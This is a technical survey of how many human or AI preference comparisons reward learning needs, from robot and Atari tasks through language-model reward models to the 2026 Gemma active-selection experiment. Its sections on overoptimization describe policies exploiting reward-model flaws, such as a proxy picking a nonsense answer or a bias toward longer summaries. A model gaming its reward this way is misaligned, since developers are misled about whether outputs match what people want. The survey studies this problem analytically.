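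Several successors changed which clips people see or how the agent explores. *PB²* (2025) describes RUNE as exploring where the reward is uncertain, QPA as asking about behaviour close to the current policy, and RIME as handling wrong labels. PB² trains a population of agents to produce more varied behaviour. Its navigation experiments allow only 4 to 20 comparisons, all from a simulated annotator that answers at random when two clips are nearly equal. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips whose motions are easy to tell apart, on the view that a comparison helps only if a person can make it reliably. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues select comparisons in batches so several people can answer at once, and report results competitive with training on the true reward.

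*Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts from a rough hand-written reward and uses comparisons to correct it. Five human volunteers gave 400 answers while a simulated robot arm learned to open a window, at a rate of 20 for every 10,000 steps. The method learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often. However, the volunteers could see each clip's cumulative reward, so their answers may have been more consistent than unaided judgements.

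That rate is 2,000 comparisons per million steps, about 18 times the Atari figure, even though the total number of comparisons is far smaller. Algorithms that reuse stored experience have reduced the number of steps faster than the number of labels. A low ratio of labels to steps can therefore mean just that the reinforcement learning used more steps than it needed.

### Ten comparisons on recorded data

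*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses as few as ten comparisons per task. Its learner has no access to the environment and learns from a recorded dataset without rewards. For the robot-arm tasks, this dataset holds 1,000 attempts. A competent scripted controller with added noise made 50 of them, and a version of that controller that acts at random 80% of the time made the other 950.

OPRIDE fits two reward models and uses each to estimate the future reward that follows from a clip. It then selects the pair of clips for which the two models disagree most about the difference in future reward. Suppose two actions end the task immediately, with very uncertain rewards, while two others lead to a much better outcome. Comparing the first two would improve the reward model a lot, but no good policy would take either. Selecting pairs by future reward avoids such comparisons. On a sweeping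 task, this rule scored 78.5, compared with 18.2 for choosing pairs by disagreement about the reward.

OPRIDE averaged 65.3 across ten robot-arm tasks with ten scripted labels, while the best competing method averaged 57.0. The table adds a control that Yang and colleagues ran, in which every step has a reward of zero and the learner receives no labels.

| Task | Reward of zero | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
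| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 50.3 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 56.7 | 55.3 | 59.5 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 38.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 84.0 |

Learning from recorded data keeps the policy close to behaviour in the dataset, which can be enough for a fair score. On the push task, ten comparisons did not improve the score, though another of the paper's tables gives 59.1 for the same setting, slightly better than with zero reward. But on coffee-push, ten comparisons did nearly as well as a hundred. The data already contain competent behaviour, so the labels are needed only to identify it.

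The paper's theorem doesn't explain these results. Its bound contains the reciprocal of the link function's slope at the largest possible gap. For clips of 50 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this factor exceeds 10¹⁷.

Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE with human comparisons on five Atari games. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, or 750 per game if the learner pooled them. OPRIDE had the highest score in all five games, but the paper gives no result for training on the true reward, so it doesn't show how much using comparisons lowered the scores.

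*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted and human labels on seven recorded datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The drop came entirely from two datasets of a walking robot, and the score on one of them fell from 108.1 to 90.8. The other five scored slightly higher on average with human labels. Most label counts in this field come from scripted annotators, and these results suggest that using them in place of people is often harmless but can be misleading for particular tasks.

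*MAPL* (2026) describes how researchers have begun using pretrained models instead of people to compare robot behaviour, first for handling objects and more recently for walking. These comparisons require computation rather than human time, so the number of labels matters much less than whether the model's judgements agree with people's.

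## Reward models for summarization and chat: how many comparisons were collected

Language-model projects collected far more comparisons than the 700 to 5,500 per task used for simulated robots and Atari games. Published totals range from about 65,000 in 2020 to 40 million in 2025. These totals are hard to compare because some count prompts instead of pairs and the largest include choices made by language models.

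### From 65,000 comparisons to 40 million

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Paid annotators made 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of the same post. People preferred the summaries of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time.

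OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on annotators' rankings of several responses to each of 33,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Four responses per ranking would give 198,000 pairs, equivalent to about 125,000 independent comparisons by the earlier calculation for rankings. Nine would give 1.2 million pairs, equivalent to about 406,000. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Some of that gain came from human-written demonstrations for another 13,000 prompts.

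Anthropic's annotators compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. For the harmlessness task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The released dataset has 170,000 comparisons, according to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). Bai, Jones and colleagues updated the reward models and policies with new comparisons about once a week (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

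For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million human comparisons and added several public datasets. It gathered new comparisons before each round of training because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate on responses from a policy whose outputs it was not trained on. Annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the better response on a four-level scale, and training pushed the two responses' scores further apart for stronger preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about such data, found no information in the follow-up work about how Meta used its human comparisons.

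Two projects from 2025 are much larger. *WorldPM* uses about 15 million preferences that people expressed on public forums, not for a training project. *Skywork-Reward-V2* has 40 million pairs, of which 26 million went through curation. People checked quality in a first stage, and language models guided by their judgements then extended the work to the full dataset, so the 40 million is not a count of human answers.

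| Project | Size of the dataset | Source of the choices | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 pairs | Paid annotators | 1.3B model preferred to human-written summaries 61% of the time |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Contractors | 175B model preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Anthropic's released data, 2022 | 170,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Better scores on almost all language evaluations |
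| Llama 2, 2023 | Over 1 million pairs, plus public datasets | Annotators | Better reward models and chat models as data accumulated |
| WorldPM, 2025 | About 15 million pairs | Forum users | Gains above 5% on many tasks after further fitting to human comparisons |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million curated | People and language models | 1.7B reward model beats the best earlier 70B one on average |

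The results in the last column use different scales, so the table can't show how much an extra comparison helps. Measuring that requires experiments that vary the amount of data and keep everything else fixed.

### What a doubling of the data buys

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, so the eightfold increase added a little over three points. If the trend continued, another five points would take about 1.5 million comparisons. Doubling model size added 1.8 points, about as much as tripling the data.

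Human labels are too expensive for a large grid of such experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. In every comparison, they labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

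With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. A proxy that always predicts 50% has an average loss (negative log-likelihood) of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per comparison.

| Training data | Held-out loss | Improvement on chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

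The second and third rows involve the same amount of training, but only the third shows a substantial improvement. Repeating old comparisons did not give the proxies the information they lacked. Beyond the threshold, larger proxies improved faster, although they did not reach it much earlier. Gao and colleagues mention that other experiments inside OpenAI contradicted this last result, so it may be specific to their setup.

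WorldPM, which trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, found that the gains continue at millions of comparisons on some kinds of test but not others. Models got steadily better at recognizing deceptive features in a response as the data and model size grew. On questions with well-defined answers, only the larger models improved. On subjective preferences, which came from a limited number of people or AI systems, there was no trend.

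The last result seems to conflict with the steady gains for summaries, whose quality is also a matter of taste. The results probably differ because Stiennon and colleagues trained and tested on the same group of annotators, whom they had coached to apply the same criteria. Forum users have other criteria, so even millions of their choices may not be enough to predict what a particular small group likes.

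### Why accuracy levels off

As a reward model improves, the pairs it still misorders are mostly those with similar rewards, and correcting them barely raises measured accuracy. For a pair with a reward gap of 0.2, a perfect reward model agrees with an annotator's choice 55% of the time, while one that reverses the order agrees 45% of the time.

Disagreement among annotators also sets a ceiling. In the summarization data, two annotators who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time. If a share p of annotators prefers one summary, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible prediction of a single vote is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Two extreme cases fit the 72%:

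- On every pair, 83% of annotators prefer the same summary. A perfect reward model would then match 83% of votes.
- Annotators are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A perfect reward model would match only 72%.

If annotators differ only by chance, every other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling between these two. Stiennon and colleagues report that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, was approaching the accuracy of a single human, so the ceiling probably explains part of the flattening.

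Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three annotators increased agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one vote per pair, because the same budget then covers three times as many pairs. Labels that annotators had marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still improved the reward model.

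### When the policy optimizes the reward

Held-out accuracy measures how accurately a reward model ranks responses similar to its training data, but optimization favours responses that the model scores too highly. Best-of-n sampling, a simple form of optimization, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic (at n = 30,000 the proxy picked a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55), but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

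With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score relative to the start is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimization undoes it. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For the arbitrary values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n sampling reaches with about 1,400 responses. Halving β would double the height of the peak and move it to a KL divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

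More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. However, α and β changed less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues do not offer a formula for how far extra data postpones the fall in gold score. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimization equally well, whether the loss came from more data or from a larger network. All their proxies belonged to one family of models and learned from one gold model. Shang and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy was a poor predictor of the results of training across 13 quite different reward models.

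The same decline appears with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to different degrees against an earlier reward model, fitted to about three-quarters of the final data. People liked the summaries better after light optimization, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Optimization of the final policies stopped at KL divergences of 14 and 18.

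One flaw a policy could exploit was a bias towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, don't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

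Collecting new comparisons between rounds of training should help, as in Anthropic's weekly updates. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β are the same in every round.

### How far to optimize for a given number of comparisons

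*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes the formula that was missing in 2022, one in terms of the number of comparisons. It treats the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A dataset of M comparisons includes at most 2M different responses, and the data give no information about the others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. The best of m draws lies about s√(2 ln m) above the average, so the gain grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

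The KL divergence imposes a similar limit. A policy within a divergence K of the starting model can gain at most s√(2K). Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit from 3.3 to 3.9 standard deviations. The useful amount of optimization is about K = ln(pM). For best-of-n sampling, this means that twice as many comparisons justify choosing among twice as many responses.

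To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to produce up to 300,000 comparisons, then fitted proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

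A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy was trained on noisy labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart over this range. Doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three-quarters as much reward as doubling from 600 to 1,200 under the √(log M) curve, whereas both doublings add the same amount under the log M curve. Both curves are consistent with the roughly constant gain per doubling for summaries, although that study measured accuracy rather than reward. Neither curve has a threshold like the 2,000 comparisons reported by Gao and colleagues.

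The experiment supports the curve better than it supports the theory behind it. Under the theory, comparisons don't help with responses that nobody has compared, but the proxies improved on the starting model even though all the test responses were new. The design is also unusual in having 300 compared pairs for each prompt. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so the curve partly measures the benefit of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training for future work.

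### How 65,000 labels can train billions of weights

A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit of information, so the whole summarization dataset carries at most 8 kilobytes, far too little to determine 6.7 billion weights. But pretraining on 200 to 300 billion tokens of text had already given the weights useful values. Stiennon and colleagues then trained the model to write summaries, added the usual scoring layer, and trained the resulting reward model on the comparisons.

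This model's internal representation has 4,096 features, so its scoring layer has 4,096 weights, and there were about 16 comparisons per weight. If only that layer were trainable and the compared summaries were close in quality, the large-sample formula for linear rewards would give a typical error of about 0.5 in the difference between two summaries' rewards. An error of that size often reverses the order of two summaries with similar rewards, but rarely does so when their rewards differ by two units.

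All the weights were trainable, a case the formula doesn't cover. But training went through the comparisons only once, in about 1,000 small updates, so it probably adjusted the reward model's existing features more than it built new ones.

Two results fit this explanation. The reward model had learned only from Reddit posts, but on summaries of news articles it agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). It could hardly have learned to judge news summaries from the Reddit comparisons alone. In WorldPM, a first round of training on forum preferences improved reward models that were then fitted to datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human comparisons.

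### The cost of labels and of reinforcement learning

The summarization project documents both sides of the budget.

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Human comparisons | 64,832 |
| Annotators' time | Thousands of hours |
| Episodes of reinforcement learning, per policy | 1 million |
| Computing for the 6.7B policy's reinforcement learning | About 320 GPU-days |

A thousand hours of annotation would be 56 seconds per comparison, and 3,000 hours would be nearly three minutes. Summaries take far longer to judge than robot clips because annotators have to read the post, and in this project they also wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post.

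At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 320 GPU-days cost about $15,000, which would pay for about 1,000 hours of annotation at an assumed $15 per hour. Since the project used thousands of hours, the labels probably cost more than the reinforcement learning, even before counting the time researchers spent training and checking annotators. Labour was also the larger cost for one Atari game in 2017. The balance may differ for much larger models, whose training needs more computing per episode.

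Each episode produces one summary, and the policy ran about 15 episodes for each human comparison. An episode has at most 48 steps, one per token, so there were at least 1,350 comparisons per million steps, compared with 110 for Atari. The policy trained on about 270,000 posts and summarized each one three or four times, and the reward model scored every summary.

The project also reused its labels across reward models. The first batch of about 10,800 comparisons helped train four successive generations, because Stiennon and colleagues trained each new generation on all the data collected so far. In the last generation, they used reward models of two sizes to train one policy each for a million episodes, or about 31 scored summaries per comparison in total. Over-optimization limits this kind of reuse.

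### AI-made comparisons and automatic checks

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human comparisons of harmlessness with an AI system's, but people still compared responses for helpfulness. In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2 used language-model judges to extend a human-supervised dataset to tens of millions of pairs. In research on RLHF methods, a reward model often makes all the comparisons, as in the Llama 3 experiments described earlier.

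More comparisons from an AI judge do not correct the judge's errors. Gao and colleagues used a gold model trained on InstructGPT's human rankings to label 100,000 synthetic comparisons. These could train a proxy to imitate the gold model more closely, but they contained no new information about human preferences. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments therefore do not capture a second source of over-optimization, the difference between the labels and what people want.

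Some training needs no comparisons because software can check each response and return the reward, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as the newest of three main kinds of post-training, after fine-tuning on examples and fine-tuning on preferences. He wrote in 2026 that it improves performance on tasks with verifiable answers, while preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

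By 2026, automatic checks had taken over part of post-training but had not replaced preference training. It is less clear how much of the remaining preference data still comes from people, because published totals such as Skywork's 40 million comparisons combine human and AI judgements. Lambert gives the example of someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. No program can check whether a blunt or a warm reply is better, so a developer who wants to train for that difference still needs a person's preference or a model's prediction of it.

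## Choosing which responses to compare: design theory and the 2026 Gemma experiment

Most RLHF projects draw prompts at random and have people compare whatever responses the model writes. Many of these comparisons add little information, because earlier ones already settle the answer or the two responses barely differ. An algorithm that chooses which responses to compare can select the pairs whose reward gap is still most uncertain.

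For a linear reward, that uncertainty depends on the features. Let z be the difference between the features of two responses, and let V be the average of zzᵀ over the n comparisons made so far. If the rewards are close, each vote has Fisher information 1/4, and the estimated gap for a pair has a variance of about

4 · zᵀV⁻¹z / n.

The quantity zᵀV⁻¹z is large when few comparisons cover the direction of z, so the next pair to compare should be the one with the largest value.

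### A design for two features

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two responses each. For 999 prompts, the responses differ only in accuracy, so z = (1, 0). For the last prompt, they differ only in tact, so z = (0, 1). If a share w of the votes goes to the last prompt, V has 1 − w and w on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance is then 4/((1 − w)n) for the accuracy gaps and 4/(wn) for the tact gap.

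In a D-optimal design, the shares maximize the determinant of V, which makes the confidence region for the weights as small as possible. Here the determinant is w(1 − w), so half the votes should go to the last prompt.

| Design | Share of votes on the last prompt | Votes for a standard error of 0.2 on every gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over prompts | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| D-optimal | 50% | 200 |

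The 500-fold saving applies only to the worst-measured gap. In large samples, both designs have the same squared error averaged over the 1,000 prompts. Uniform sampling has half the variance on each of the 999 accuracy gaps, which exactly offsets its much larger variance on the tact gap.

A design can also improve the average by choosing pairs that differ more. Suppose there is one feature, and 99 pairs differ in it by 0.1 while one pair differs by 1. Asking only about the last pair gives the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a fiftieth of the votes. This works as long as the difference isn't so large that nearly everyone votes the same way.

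Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the design that maximizes the determinant of V also minimizes the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z, and that this minimum equals d, the number of features, which is 2 in the example. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions in which people rank K responses. An optimal design needs at most d(d + 1)/2 of the available questions, however many there are.

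For pairs, their guarantee is that after n votes the squared error of every gap is at most of order

(d² + d log(1/δ)) / n.

With d = 100, a largest error of 0.1 and constants set to 1, this is about a million votes. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the bound. In an example similar to the one above, the same style of proof gives a rate of dL/n for uniform sampling, where L is the number of prompts. For rankings of K responses, the bound has an extra factor of K⁶, which Mukherjee and colleagues say may not be tight. They also have no matching lower bound.

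The design doesn't depend on people's answers, so a company can compute it in advance and send out all the questions at once. But it ignores the reward gaps, which nobody knows yet, so it may select pairs on which everyone agrees. This matters little under the theorem's assumptions, which limit the gaps to 2. At that limit, a vote still provides 42% as much information as a vote on an even pair. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive version and saw no benefit for pairs.

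In their experiments the optimal design needed between a third and three-fifths as many answers as the closest competitor:

| Data | Features | Rankings, optimal design | Rankings, closest competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, 400 questions with 4 answers | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar, 2,000 questions with 5 answers | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic, 2,000 questions with 2 answers | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

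A program generated all the rankings from a linear reward. For the last two rows, the researchers first fitted that reward to the real preferences in the dataset. The experiments therefore test the choice of questions when the linear model is exactly right.

### What uniform sampling can miss

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that a learner who draws prompts uniformly can end up with a bad policy. In its example, there are N prompts with two responses each, and the learner gets T votes, far fewer than N. The feature difference is (1, 0) on every prompt but one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α · (1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

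With 10,000 prompts, 500 votes and α = 18.4, there is at least a 90% probability that the sample misses the odd prompt and every vote goes to the better response. In that case, maximum likelihood with the weight vector's length limited to α puts all the weight on the first feature. The fitted gap on the odd prompt is −9.2 instead of 9.2, so the policy picks the worse response there. One vote on that prompt would almost always correct the mistake.

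The theorem measures loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss in this example is only about 0.0009. The result matters most where a rare prompt, such as one about a medical emergency, is important, and less where a developer cares about average quality. The result also depends on the odd prompt having a feature that no other prompt tests.

Their algorithm, APO, looks at every prompt and every pair of responses, and asks about the pair with the largest uncertainty. It calculates uncertainty from past comparisons much as above, but weights each one by σ'(fitted gap), so that near-unanimous votes count for less. The loss on the worst prompt then falls like 1/√T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons for a loss of ε is

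S³ · κ · d² / ε²,

where S limits the length of the weight vector and κ is the reciprocal of the link's slope at the largest possible gap. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, this gives 640,000 comparisons for a largest gap of 1 and 450 million for a largest gap of 4. By collecting its own data, APO avoids the coverage factor Λ in the bound for a fixed dataset, but choosing the questions doesn't remove the cost of large gaps.

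Das and colleagues tested a batch version on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the annotator. A GPT-2 reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by the method was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. On Anthropic's data, policies trained with labels for 2,000 chosen pairs beat policies trained with labels for 2,000 random pairs 60% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately included many close pairs in the training set so that selection would matter. Mukherjee and colleagues ran tests on other data, where APO and uniform sampling were both among the closest competitors on three of four problems.

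### When the questions can stop

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), prompts arrive at random, and the algorithm decides only whether to ask people about each one. It draws one response at random and picks a second that could plausibly be the best. People compare the two only if the uncertainty about their difference in reward exceeds a threshold.

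Each vote reduces the uncertainty in one direction, so only a limited number of pairs can ever exceed the threshold. Let Δ be the smallest gap between a best response and a worse one, over all prompts. With a threshold proportional to Δ/√d, a pair that falls below it is well enough understood that no error of size Δ can remain, and the algorithm already picks the best response. The total number of questions is

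Õ(d²/Δ²),

no matter how many prompts arrive. Kong and Yang's count of good/bad labels relies on a margin in the same way.

This formula treats the slope of the link as a constant. If α is the smallest slope, the limit in the proof is d²/(α²Δ²). With 20 features, Δ = 0.2 and a largest gap of 1, this is about 260,000 questions, and the constants in the proof raise it to more than 30 trillion. The algorithm also needs Δ as an input. Among thousands of prompts for a chatbot, some will have two responses of almost equal quality, which makes Δ tiny and the limit too large to be useful.

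A practical version, ADPO, applies the idea to DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. It treats a small fitted gap as a sign of uncertainty, so it collects a label when the gap is below 1.5 and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the text and the label counts support this reading.) The table shows the average score on six public benchmarks.

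| Method | Labels | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, partway through training | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without its own predictions | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

ADPO did better than DPO with about half the labels, but selection doesn't seem to be the reason. Without the model's own predictions, training on the selected labels gave slightly worse results than training on a similar number of unselected ones. Adding labels also has little effect on these benchmark scores, since the last 26,000 raised DPO's score by only 0.06 points. ADPO's advantage came mostly from one test of truthfulness, and it did worse than DPO in mathematics and general knowledge.

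A small fitted gap between two responses is a poor sign that another comparison would be informative. Two equally good responses have a gap near zero no matter how many people have compared them, and comparing them again adds no information. The Gemma experiment uses a measure that distinguishes pairs of similar quality from pairs the model has learned little about.

### The Gemma experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a tenfold reduction in the labels needed for a general-purpose language model. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on text and example responses, but not on preferences. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, with another 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

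The annotator was a program that scored both responses with a reward model, then chose one at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The reward model was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. Success was measured by the win rate, which is the same program's average probability of choosing the trained model's response over the starting model's on the evaluation prompts.

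The team compared four ways of collecting 64 choices at a time:

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Choice of pair | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all choices |
| Periodic | Policy from the last retraining | Random | From scratch after every 25,600 choices |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 responses | Small update after every 64 choices |
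| Information-directed | Current policy | The most informative two of 16 | As online, plus the uncertainty model |

All four fit a reward model to the choices and then use it to train the policy. The team also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, as DPO does, but the results were worse than with a reward model.

### A hundred opinions about each response

To measure uncertainty, the information-directed algorithm adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which gives its own estimate of every reward. They all take the same internal representation of the prompt and response as input. Each estimate is the sum of the outputs of two parts, a network with fixed random weights and a network that learns from the choices.

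Training adjusts the trained part to offset the random part on the kinds of responses found in the training data, so the 100 estimates agree there. On other kinds of responses, the random parts still make the estimates differ, so disagreement indicates a lack of data. The additions increase the model's size by well under 5%.

For each prompt the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first response of a pair, and the algorithm asks about the pair for which these predictions have the largest variance. Suppose the ensemble splits evenly between two opinions:

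| Pair | Predictions | Variance of the probability | Variance of the reward gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good, well understood | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Clear winner, by 6 or by 10 units | 99.75% and 99.995% | 0.0000015 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar | 20% and 80% | 0.09 | 1.9 |

The algorithm picks the third pair, while ADPO's rule would pick the first. A rule based on the variance of the reward gap would pick the second, where a vote is nearly certain to go to the same response under both opinions. Using probabilities avoids such pairs because, at the flat ends of the logistic curve, a change in the reward gap barely changes the probability of a vote.

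This rule is closely related to optimal design. For small disagreements, the variance of the probability is about σ'(gap)² times the variance of the gap. For a linear reward, the variance of the gap is proportional to zᵀV⁻¹z. The ensemble allows a similar calculation for a neural network whose features change during training.

One prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. Of the 16 responses, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

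### The affirmative nudge

In online training, the policy improves for a number of batches and then its win rate collapses, a problem that has little to do with how pairs are chosen. Lowering the learning rate delays the collapse and saving earlier versions limits the damage, but both gave worse final results than the team's solution.

In each update, the training signal for a response is p − 1/2, where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other response in its pair. A positive signal raises the response's probability under the policy and a negative signal lowers it. The team adds a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. If p is 0.7 for one response and ε is 0.05, that response's signal rises from +0.20 to +0.25 and the other's rises from −0.20 to −0.15.

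Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, including text the reward model has never scored. The nudge makes the upward pushes larger than the downward ones, which would otherwise be equal, and so favors responses the policy already writes. A penalty for moving away from a running average of recent policies also slows the drift.

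### More than ten times fewer choices

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed algorithm reached the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Periodic and online training both did better than offline training but worse than the information-directed algorithm.

The paper gives a multiplier only for the complete method, and its design makes the contribution of online collection hard to isolate. The online algorithm differs from the offline one in several ways at once:

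- People compare responses from the current policy instead of the starting model.
- The policy training includes the nudge.
- The policy learns from the highest- and lowest-scored of 16 responses, whereas offline training uses random pairs.
- Each batch of choices leads to two policy updates, the second on a further 64 prompts without any new choices.

The last two would help even with the same comparisons, because they make more use of the reward model. Periodic training isolates the effect of fresh responses more cleanly, but it first retrains after 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 it is still collecting the same data as offline training.

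The step from the online algorithm to the information-directed one is much easier to interpret. Both draw 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and train in a similar way. They differ mainly in which two responses the annotator sees. The information-directed algorithm, which uses an ensemble, also has a larger scoring network, but the team found that a larger network didn't help the other algorithms. The further improvement in win rate is therefore good evidence that choosing pairs by uncertainty reduces the number of labels needed, at least with this annotator.

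The online methods saved labels without generating much more text. They generate 32 responses per choice, or about 640,000 for 20,000 choices. For each choice, offline training generates two responses to compare and, if its policy updates also use 64 prompts each, about two more for training, which makes about 800,000 for 200,000 choices. The online methods therefore use about eight times as many episodes (responses) per comparison.

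### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion with offline training. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and extended both curves. If b₁ belongs to the information-directed curve and b₂ to the offline one, the gain in efficiency grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). The projection therefore depends on the ratio of two fitted exponents. Starting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices, different ratios give very different results:

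| b₁/b₂ | Gain at a million choices |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 2.18 | 1,000 |

The offline curve also has to hold for 5,000 times as many choices as the largest run used. Its formula approaches a win rate of 100%, which is probably unattainable. For example, if the starting model already gives the correct one-word answer to a prompt, no new response can win much more than half of the comparisons. If offline training levels off below the win rate that the other method reaches, no number of labels would make up the difference, and a ratio of labels would be meaningless.

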